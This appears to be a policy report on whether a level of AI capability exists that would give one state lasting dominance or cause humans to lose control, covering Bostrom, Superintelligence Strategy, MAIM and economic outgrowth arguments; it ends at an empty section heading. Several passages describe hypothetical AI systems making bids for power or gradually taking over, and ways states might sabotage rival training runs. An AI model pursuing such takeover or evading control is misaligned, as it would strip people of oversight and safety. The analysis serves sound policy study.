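# Disagreement over whether a decisive AI threshold exists

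## What a decisive AI threshold would be, and how doubting it differs from expecting it late

A decisive AI threshold is a level of artificial intelligence (AI) capability at which either the first state or company to reach it gains lasting dominance over everyone else, or humans lose control of the systems they have built. Researchers, officials and companies disagree about whether any such level exists. Those who expect one often compare AI with the atomic bomb, while those who expect none prefer to compare it with electricity or the steam engine, which transformed economies over decades as firms and governments learned to use them.

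Both views appear in Washington's policy debate. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) opens with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries began to grow much faster than the rest, then describes the administration's policy as groundwork for American dominance in AI. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, criticizes current US strategy, starting from the claim that AI has "no single threshold that confers decisive, let alone permanent advantage".

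A better-known dispute is over how soon AI of a given capability will arrive. It is easily confused with the dispute over whether a decisive threshold exists, because someone who is unworried about very powerful AI may think either that it is decades away or that it is close but won't be decisive. The difference hardly shows in ordinary conversation. It shows when states negotiate limits on AI, because the same news can transform one doubter's position and leave the other's unchanged.

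### Decisive strategic advantage

The central term, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that outthink humans. By his definition, an actor has this advantage when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Later writers quote this definition and build on it, including Tom Davidson in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025).

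Bostrom's definition sets a very high bar. Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to install or keep the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The island is weaker evidence than the wars because, as he partly concedes, no industrial country has much to gain there. But his general point still holds. A country could be strong enough to win a war at heavy cost, or to get its way in most negotiations, and still fall well short of Bostrom's definition.

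Destructive power alone does not meet the threshold either. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the term, cautions that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction. It also says that what counts as a decisive advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that purpose today.

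Perhaps the closest historical case is the early Cold War. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale writes that from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war, but Eisenhower recoiled from the expected number of dead, and the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. The Soviet Union then acquired bombers and later intercontinental missiles, which gave it a second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. Any decisive advantage over a nuclear power today would have to defeat that capability by destroying the missiles and submarines, killing the leaders who could order retaliation, or shielding the attacker's population.

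The Eisenhower case raises the question of whether an advantage can be decisive if its holder would not use it. Bostrom separates having the advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale thinks a weapon that its owner would never use can hardly count, so he requires both the ability to stop all rivals from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own, and a plausible political will to do it. By his definition, the same weapon can be decisive for one actor and worthless to another. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy could contemplate using it. For treaty purposes, Bostrom's definition seems safer, since a rival's government has to plan around what the leader could do and cannot count on its scruples.

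### The other terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. Some writers use "superintelligence" to mean a system that surpasses the brightest individual, while others mean one that surpasses all of humanity combined, and those levels could be far apart.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the next round of research. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. At present the supply of human researchers limits how fast the field moves. If AI systems took over the work, the limit would become the quality of those systems, which the work keeps improving. A small lead might then widen instead of closing. Much of the case for a threshold depends on this loop, although Mateusz lists what nobody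 yet knows about it, including the conditions that would start it and where it would run out.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and armed forces. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, normally spread this way. Many sectors adopt them, and they pay off through the changes those sectors make around them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, describe a view of AGI as "transformative but ultimately diffusive". On this view, early leads erode as rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, and the open question is how long that takes. The competing view in the same study is that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let a leader entrench itself permanently.

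A cap is an agreed upper limit on AI development, usually on the amount of computation used to train a system. A halt is an agreed stop to development beyond a stated point. Proposals can combine these with other measures. In "AI 2040", a roadmap for delaying superintelligence that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote with many co-authors, the United States and China open their AI research to each other to an extraordinary degree. Kokotajlo discussed the roadmap in an interview for Lawfare, a legal and security publication. Caps and halts both require governments to agree on a specific limit. A government that expects a decisive threshold will want the limit set safely below it, while one that expects no threshold will find any limit arbitrary and ask what it gets in return for respecting it.

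### Dominance and loss of control

The definition at the start of this section covers two alternative levels of capability. At the dominance threshold, one actor can impose its will on all others. At the loss-of-control threshold, no human actor can reliably impose its will on the AI. The two thresholds may not coincide, and a person can believe that either exists without believing that the other does.

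Someone who believes AI could bring dominance but not loss of control must be confident that whoever builds the system will be able to direct it, because a builder who cannot direct it gains nothing by winning the race. Believing only in loss of control is just as coherent. Mateusz observes that an AI system might be able to take over or badly destabilize civilization without being able to reliably tilt the geopolitical order towards the country that built it.

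The threshold may also be different for an AI system than for a state. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, applies Bostrom's definition to an AI system instead of a state and asks how much capability the system would need. Superintelligence in every field is more than enough. A few "crucial capabilities", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation, might be enough, and the level required would depend on the world's defences at the time. Sotala also defines a lesser condition, a major strategic advantage, which is enough to cause a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths but not to achieve world domination. In one of his scenarios, many weak, badly controlled systems each make an early bid for power despite poor odds, because each calculates that a stronger competitor will otherwise take power first.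 AI could then cause enormous human losses before any state came near a dominance threshold.

A government that believes only that crossing the threshold would bring dominance has a reason to cross it first, while one that believes only that crossing it would bring loss of control has a reason to want nobody to cross it, itself included. Both might sign an agreement to halt, but the first would sign for fear of losing the race and might defect if it thought it could win.

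### Three doctrines

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to sort expert opinion along these lines. Its four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture, and they end by calling for urgent international coordination. They collected public statements by prominent figures and found three clusters.

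Adherents of the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated research would make its lead in AI self-reinforcing, and new military technology would let it neutralize its opponents easily. Adherents of the *extinction doctrine* mostly agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but they expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence and end up extinct or permanently disempowered. Adherents of the *replacement doctrine* expect AI to take over some or most human tasks, perhaps greatly disrupting employment and politics. They do not expect it to produce a weapon that lets one state prevail over all others, and they expect humanity to survive and a recognizable economy to continue.

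In this report's terms, the first two doctrines each assert a threshold and the third denies both. Amadori and colleagues find that the first two camps both regard a superintelligence as uncontrollable unless its makers first solve the alignment problem, the technical problem of getting a system to act on its operators' goals. The two camps disagree about whether a solution will come in time.

The paper acknowledges that many experts fit more than one category. People who mainly expect dominance often also give a substantial probability to catastrophe. Some who expect extinction accept the dominance camp's account of great-power rivalry and think that rivalry makes extinction more likely, because racing states cut corners on safety. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is cited under all three categories. He has expressed hope that a temporary American lead could become durable,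 put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, and written an essay about a future of great scientific progress within a familiar political order. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose essay series *Situational Awareness* did much to spread the dominance view, is on the paper's short list of people who fit one category fairly cleanly, though a footnote a few lines later quotes him on superintelligences that might "conspire to cut out the humans". The doctrines therefore classify arguments better than they classify people. The paper also relies on selected quotations rather than a survey, so it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

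The replacement doctrine is also hard to separate from the dispute over dates. Amadori and colleagues list slower progress as a typical belief of this camp, but they also say the doctrine fits essays by Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who both expect dramatic progress within a few years. So expecting slow progress cannot be what defines the doctrine. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) divides the national security world differently, and two of its three labels refer to pace. Such labels make it easy to group people who deny the threshold with people who merely expect it late.

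American policy debate has also tended to conflate these ideas. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

### Three states and a ten-year treaty

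A small calculation brings out the difference. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual government. Suppose that three states are considering a ten-year treaty to stop AI development short of some capability, for instance AI that can carry out AI research without human help. Each state has its own estimate of two quantities:

- *c*, the chance that the capability would arrive during those ten years if nobody stopped it;
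- *d*, the chance that it would be decisive if it arrived.

The chance that the treaty heads off something decisive is then *c* × *d*.

| State | Expectation | *c* | *d* | *c* × *d* | The same once *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | soon and decisive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| B | late but decisive | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| C | soon but not decisive | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

B and C initially both put the danger below one in ten, and both will probably call the treaty premature, so a diplomat from A who hears only that conclusion can't tell them apart. If it then becomes plain to everyone that the capability is close, *c* goes to 1 for all three. B's estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.9, the same as A's, while C's rises only from 0.08 to 0.1. Any change in *c* changes the product by *d* times as much, so a state with a low *d* barely responds even to dramatic news about timing.

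The length of the treaty works in the same way. Over thirty years B's *c* might be 0.7, which gives a product of 0.63, and B might well want to sign. However long the treaty runs, C's product can never exceed 0.1 unless evidence changes its estimate of *d*. If something persuaded C that *d* was 0.9, its product would rise to 0.72, while B's would not change because B already believed that.

The writer Dan Wang, who studies Chinese technology, comes close to state C. In his *2025 letter* he calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage", and he does not dispute that AI is important. He doubts the advantage because Chinese laboratories trail the American ones, but not by years. If an American laboratory built a superintelligence, he thinks the Chinese would probably follow closely, and unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States would lose its monopoly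 as it did with the atomic bomb. Faster American progress would not weaken this argument if Chinese progress sped up with it. The argument would be weaker if the American lead grew from months to years, or if there were a way to exploit a lead within weeks.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen discusses the letter and says he thinks the bomb only partly supports Wang. Getting the weapon first mattered a great deal in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second, or even third or fourth, made as much difference in the Cold War. If he is right, *d* depends on politics as well as technology, and the same lead could be decisive between states fighting for survival but tolerable between states that are only competing.

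The model is also crude in treating *c* and *d* as separate, since some evidence bears on both. The most likely example is the suddenness of progress. Pimpale argues that if AI went from human level to far beyond it in hours or weeks, the first project to take off would be far ahead of all the others. If it took months or years, several projects might advance together, and a decisive advantage would be less likely. A state that watched AI arrive early and very abruptly should therefore raise its *d* somewhat, but an early date alone gives it little reason to. A single *d* also doesn't show which threshold a state has in mind. Two governments could both say 0.9, one thinking of a rival's dominance and the other of runaway machines, and want quite different treaties.

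### Advantage without a crossing point

An intermediate position between accepting and rejecting a threshold is that advantage grows continuously and still ends up decisive, without becoming so at any single moment. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* has a good image for this: every point on the face of Mount Everest is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. The essay is about a model by Davidson in which progress is continuous but very fast. He estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

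In his Forethought essay, Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force first. In Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner considers growth of tens of percent a year plausible once robots do the work. Suppose, for illustration, that a country with a quarter of world output grows at 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows at 3 percent. It would pass half of world output in about five years and have roughly 77 percent after ten, but no single year in that decade would look like a threshold.

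The obvious objection is that ideas would leak and rivals would copy them, so the others would not stay at 3 percent. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, one participant held that preventing the spread of technology would take a large, coordinated effort. Another replied that leaks and espionage move at an ordinary human pace, so they would not become a hundred times faster if one country began advancing at a hundred times the normal speed. This reply has force only if something like that speed-up occurs, which is disputed. Kokotajlo had argued earlier that even a "soft takeoff", by which he means roughly the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, could leave one faction able to take over the world. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he restates that case more carefully, explains that one of its key arguments had an important flaw, and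 adjusts his overall view.

Copying the leader's technology may not be enough to catch up. The summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage* argues that convergence in models is different from convergence in economic outcomes. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that appeared to match the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, leading many people to conclude that convergence was inevitable. The report considers how an initial lead could compound.

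The AI researcher Paul Christiano was more doubtful in an online reading group on Bostrom's book (Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He agreed that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He did allow for one way that power could jump even if capability rose gradually. If AI research suddenly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent, because what it already owned had become far more valuable.

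Control can also be lost gradually. In the scenario Sotala calls the gradual takeover, companies and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because it benefits them, until the systems make the decisions and too much depends on them to take the functions back. Sotala's earlier *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) adds that gradual and sudden routes can combine. An AI that had slowly accumulated power might later find a way to suddenly become far more powerful.

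The calculation above does not fit this position well, because *c* measures a single arrival and this position holds that there is none. A state that holds it would need a series of capability levels, with a *d* that rises gradually from one level to the next and depends on how long the leader has been ahead. The state could still want a cap, but it could not claim that the figure in the treaty marks a threshold. If a sceptical partner asked why the limit should not be twice as high, the state would have to answer by explaining how steeply *d* rises.

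## The argument for a threshold in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) explain why they expect AI to upset the balance of power and what rival states could do about it. A government that has to defend a limit to a sceptical partner could take most of its reasons from this paper. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a supplier of training data, when the paper appeared. The three think comparisons with electricity miss the danger and prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

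"Superintelligence Strategy" argues for a dominance threshold that begins with AI systems taking over AI research. The first state to reach that point would turn a small lead into a large one. It would use that lead to invent new weapons or defences that would neutralize its rivals' forces, including nuclear forces. It would then hold its position for years or permanently.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument in June 2024, in *Situational Awareness*, with fewer reservations. He writes "would" where Hendrycks and colleagues mostly write "could" and "might". Amadori and colleagues quote his boldest lines. He found AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". If progress then accelerated sharply, a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, because those months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. He expected the leader's military advantage to be decisive even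 against a nuclear power, whose forces the leader could destroy without heavy casualties of its own.

The difference in wording matters because each uncertain step in an argument lowers the probability of its conclusion. In the treaty example above, *c* was the chance that AI capable of doing AI research arrives, and *d* the chance that it proves decisive. On this argument, *d* is the product of the probabilities of the four remaining steps, each assuming that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each of the four an 80 percent chance gets a *d* of about 0.41. At 60 percent each, *d* is about 0.13, hardly more than the figure for the doubting state C. So someone can consider every step more likely than not and still think dominance unlikely. The product covers only this route, and any other route to dominance or to loss of control would add to it.

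Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to watch three AI abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology, and AI research without human help. Their dominance argument depends mainly on automated research. They do not place the threshold at AGI because AI abilities are uneven. A system might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes, so they expect no clear point at which AGI arrives.

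### Automated research and the size of a lead

"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Together these would do the work of a million researchers, but the paper assumes only a tenfold speed-up in overall progress, enough to fit a decade into a year. Such a large discount is sensible, because experiments need chips and time no matter how many researchers design them. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance camp answers that AI could also ease shortages of chips and energy by speeding up the design and production of hardware. But hardware is made in factories, which take much longer to build than programs take to write. The argument also requires the recursion to run for many rounds before it levels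 off. "Superintelligence Strategy" states this condition openly, and only measurement can show whether it holds.

Safety also slows the process down. Hendrycks and colleagues believe people could keep control of a recursion only through meaningful human inspection, which would greatly slow it. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build a healthy lead partly so that it could "cash in" some of it on alignment work. That is a reasonable use for a lead, but the leader can't use that time to pull further ahead.

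Whether a lead widens depends on how one measures it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against the view that gradual progress would always leave the front-runner with only slightly weaker rivals, who could form a coalition against it. For most of history, he argued, a 30-year technological lead was not enough to conquer everyone else, but from the Industrial Revolution onwards it plausibly was. If AI made progress another 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

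His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that this was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks.

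A hypothetical example shows how much damage the mistake does. Suppose that a field produces 100 new ideas a year, nearly all of them public, and that the leader has 300 ideas nobody else has. The leader is then three years ahead, and the 30-year lead it needs for dominance would be 3,000 ideas. If the whole field speeds up tenfold, to 1,000 ideas a year, a three-year lead is enough by Kokotajlo's conjecture. But a three-year lead is now 3,000 ideas, and the leader's 300 put it less than four months ahead, so it is no closer to dominance than before.

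The result changes if the leader makes most of the discoveries itself and keeps them secret, because a faster general pace then gives it a larger stock of private discoveries. In the same review, Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. An intelligence recursion inside a single closed project is one way research could become that concentrated. So the claim that a small lead widens depends on secrecy and concentration, not just speed.

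### Copying

Rivals have many ways to learn what a leader knows. In his Forethought essay, Davidson cites o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model, which improved as it spent more computation on a question. He thinks that merely publishing the graph of this effect made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A company that sells access to its AI lets competitors train their own systems on the output. Foreign engineers can take apart chips, phones and robots to learn how they work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that some analysts expect espionage to make any AI advantage short-lived.

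One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the Forethought essay replied that automated research would remove the people who could leak secrets. No employee would know anything worth selling, and a foreign government could not place a human spy in a workforce of AI systems. Hacking an opponent with better AI would also become harder. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or possibly months, if other countries did not attack it or cut off its trade.

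This reply is plausible for the later stages of a recursion, but it does not help a leader at the beginning, when people still run the project and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, security is poor. They write that a previously unknown flaw in the iPhone or in the office messaging program Slack is enough to spy on most AI companies. A thief could then take the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. But stolen weights are useful only to someone with enough chips to run them, and they become outdated quickly. If progress were ten times as fast as now, weights stolen three months earlier would be as outdated as two-and-a-half-year-old weights are today.

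Suppose both sides work in complete secrecy and the leader's recursion starts six months before its rival's. At tenfold speed, the leader is five years ahead, measured at the earlier pace of progress, when the rival begins. The rival then accelerates too, and reaches each stage six months after the leader did. Aschenbrenner's claim that months could be decisive therefore depends on what the leader can build and use in those six months.

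### New weapons and nuclear retaliation

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" lets a state subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. It might come from a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, new electromagnetic pulse devices, or better drones. A "strategic monopoly" also overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the holder's mercy. Only the monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. Several of the more credible weapons the paper lists would provide only subnuclear dominance, so evidence that AI can produce them would not show that the threshold exists.

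A country that invents a weapon must also build it and use it well. "Superintelligence Strategy" notes that Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of it in the Second. The paper also acknowledges that even if a superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, the speed of construction might still depend on the country's existing industry. In passages quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. That would solve the problem, but the leader would have to complete much of an industrial revolution before its rival caught up. Cyberattacks need no factories, so they are the most likely weapon for a country with a lead of a few months.

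Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes three ways AI-assisted research might help an attacker overcome a second-strike capability. Better detection would help the attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers. More precise guidance would let the attacker destroy them with fewer civilian deaths, which would make the strike politically easier to order. Better missile defence would intercept some of the missiles that survived, so the first strike would not have to destroy them all.

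It would still have to be nearly perfect. The table assumes a hypothetical rival with 200 warheads able to reach the attacker, and treats each warhead's fate as independent of the others.

| Destroyed before launch | Shot down in flight | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 20 | practically nil |
| 95% | 90% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 82% |
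| 99% | 95% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even in the last row, the attacker has a one in ten chance of losing a city. A single submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so real warheads survive in groups, and failures would be rarer than in the table but much larger. The attacker could never rehearse the operation against the real target, so its leaders would have to trust an estimate, perhaps one produced by the same AI that designed the weapons.

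According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that the defender could defeat these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They add that AI might in some respects make nuclear forces easier to protect. The Cold War precedent also favours the defender. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt to make nuclear missiles useless, failed to produce a reliable shield despite heavy spending.

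"Superintelligence Strategy" elsewhere argues that AI favours the attacker in biological warfare and in cyberattacks on infrastructure. If that is right, a state that had lost its missiles could still do terrible damage with these other weapons. The paper makes the point about terrorists, but it applies more strongly to a great power with laboratories and many hackers. A state leading in AI would have to neutralize those means of retaliation as well.

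Believers in a threshold can reply that a superintelligence would find methods that nobody has thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about the matter to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them, and observe that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This argument is a good reason not to put the chance at zero, but it gives no reason to put it high, and a sceptical government cannot test it. Aschenbrenner's confidence that there would be "no contest" goes well beyond what the argument supports.

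Rendall and colleagues argue more convincingly that a government that feared a disarming strike might keep its forces on a hair trigger in a crisis, even if such a strike were impossible. Belief in the threshold can therefore cause a war even if the threshold doesn't exist.

A successful leader would still have to make its position last. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that its advantage might persist for years or indefinitely, and that AI surveillance could sustain a totalitarian government that nobody could remove. According to Amadori and colleagues, the dominance camp expects the leader to stop all other AI programmes, by threats or by force. Doing so would take will as much as capability, as Eisenhower's refusal to wage preventive war showed. A leader that held back would probably see its rivals catch up. Amadori and colleagues also doubt that the winning state could be sure of its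 own internal stability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" among the possible results of the first AGI, since progress might meet bottlenecks and competitors might soon catch up.

### Dominance through growth

The economic route to dominance that Davidson considers in the Forethought essay avoids the nuclear problem. His argument begins with a change in how economies grow. At present, if two countries both grow at 3 percent a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. AI and robots would let a country turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output. The growth rate could then rise with the size of the economy. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

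Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. In this equation the growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

If two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output and at first grow by 6 and 4 percent a year, the larger has 69 percent of the total after ten years, 86 percent after fifteen, and 98 percent after sixteen and a half. Two months later the equation gives it infinite output, which no real economy can have, so the figures show only the direction of the effect. They also depend on an acceleration in growth that, as Davidson acknowledges, most economists do not expect.

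Trade affects how large a country must be to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely among themselves, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others. He thinks the United States might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says a similar increase would take the American share to about 70 percent. (He presumably means an eightfold increase in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter would exceed total world output.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

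Breaking off trade would hurt, because no country makes everything it needs. An American government, for instance, would have to replace the chipmaking machines that the Dutch company ASML supplies. Davidson imagines a break that temporarily cuts everyone's output to a third. The leader would keep its share of the total, and would soon recover if output later doubled every year. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to negotiate favourable terms.

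Davidson finds copying a more serious obstacle, and his own example counts against the threshold. American AI would be most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are in other countries. Competing American companies would therefore sell their systems to, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban its own companies' most profitable sales, against the wishes of much of the public. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

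That verdict makes the threshold depend on policy rather than technology. A country could reach the necessary level of AI and never become dominant because its firms kept selling. A treaty that capped training would therefore address only part of the danger, and a rival might reasonably be more interested in a promise about trade.

Space may be an exception, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth and a country that claimed the rest would have no economic equal. But Davidson is unsure whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could seize nearly all of those resources. If it could not, expanding into space would only help a country that was already dominant stay that way.

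### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues accept most of Aschenbrenner's reasoning but recommend nearly the opposite policy. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race and, once victory was certain, offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits. Hendrycks and colleagues think China would not wait that long. They argue that a national project to build superintelligence would be visible from space and open to attack, and that a rival that took the threat seriously would try to stop it before it succeeded.

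"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that bids for a strategic monopoly can expect others to disable its project, whether they fear that it will succeed or that its builders will lose control, since either outcome would threaten their survival. The expectation of sabotage should discourage the attempt.

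A rival would begin with espionage. It could then interfere secretly, for example by bribing insiders to tamper with training data or hacking the training process to make the finished system perform poorly. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which would help hide the sabotage. The rival could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The leader would find it hard to protect itself. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that data centres above ground cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that underground ones might take three to five times as long to build and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars.

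"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that this standoff largely exists already but needs care to remain stable. It recommends that states make clear in advance which actions would bring which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. AI systems might do the inspecting and report whether a site complied without revealing its secrets. The standoff is meant to be temporary, ending with a slow recursion under international supervision and negotiated sharing of the benefits.

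MAIM addresses one weakness of the treaties that Hendrycks and colleagues criticize, which is that a promise to stop means little without inspection or a penalty for cheating. It is also in tension with their case for dominance. Sabotage is easy only if rivals can see into the leader's project, and rivals who can see into it can probably copy some of what they find, which makes a lasting monopoly less likely. Both claims can still be true, because wrecking a project takes less knowledge than reproducing it. But a state has to assume the same level of secrecy when it assesses the danger of a monopoly and when it plans to prevent one.

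Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be carried out. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless, though they accept that a government might take the risk if a rival's AI were plainly improving at runaway speed. A case that Hendrycks and colleagues mention as a precedent supports this doubt. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and understood exactly what an atomic bomb could do, but China still tested one in 1964.

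### Deterring a state that sees no threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM needs no lengthy negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". But a government that rejects the threshold disagrees about what that situation is. Nuclear deterrence had a firmer basis, because both superpowers had seen what happened to Hiroshima and a missile launch is unmistakable. A training run looks like a bid for dominance only to someone who already believes that AI can confer it.

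A state's willingness to threaten sabotage depends on *q*, its estimate of the chance that a rival's project ends in that rival's dominance or in loss of control. Let *L* be what the state would lose in that event, and *S* the loss it expects from carrying out sabotage, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if *q* × *L* is greater than *S*, or equivalently if *q* is greater than *S*/*L*. Where a missile strike might start a nuclear war, *S* could be, say, 30 percent of *L*, so a state whose *q* is 0.9 would act and one whose *q* is 0.1 would not. If the sabotage were secret and *S* were only 1 percent of *L*, the second state might act too. But secret sabotage deters nobody until its victim knows about it, and a deterrent threat has to include the more dangerous steps further up the escalation ladder, so a government that describes AI as the new electricity can't credibly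 threaten to risk a war over a data centre.

The consequences depend on which side doubts that the threshold exists. If the leader believes in it and its rival does not, the rival issues no threat and the leader keeps racing. If the rival believes in it and the leader does not, the rival makes a threat that makes little sense to the leader. The leader sees a foreign power preparing to attack buildings that serve its banks, hospitals and factories. Demands for inspection look like a pretext for spying, and talk of "destabilizing" projects looks like an attempt to hold back its economy. The leader may respond by fortifying its data centres or threatening retaliation, and the rival will then take the fortifications as proof that the project was dangerous. If neither side believes in the threshold, neither makes a threat, which is harmless unless the threshold does exist, in which case it is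 disastrous.

These cases are plausible. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have direct evidence of it. They also find that China, at least in public, does not talk or act as if it were racing the United States to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's plan has the same difficulty as MAIM, because his offer to China works only if Beijing agrees that it has lost something decisive. A government that expects AI to spread like earlier technologies would see the American lead as temporary and wait.

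Using the argument for dominance to persuade the doubter is dangerous, because a state that comes to believe in a decisive prize has a new reason to fear its rival's project and an equally good reason to start its own. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that *Situational Awareness* helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe by presenting AI as a contest for national survival. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold.

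A warning about loss of control carries less of this risk, because it gives a state no reason to race. Hendrycks and colleagues also give this warning, and they state it more firmly than the argument for dominance. They write that losing control would be "highly likely and the default" if anyone ran an intelligence recursion at full speed with today's safeguards.

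## The argument against a threshold in "AI as Normal Technology"

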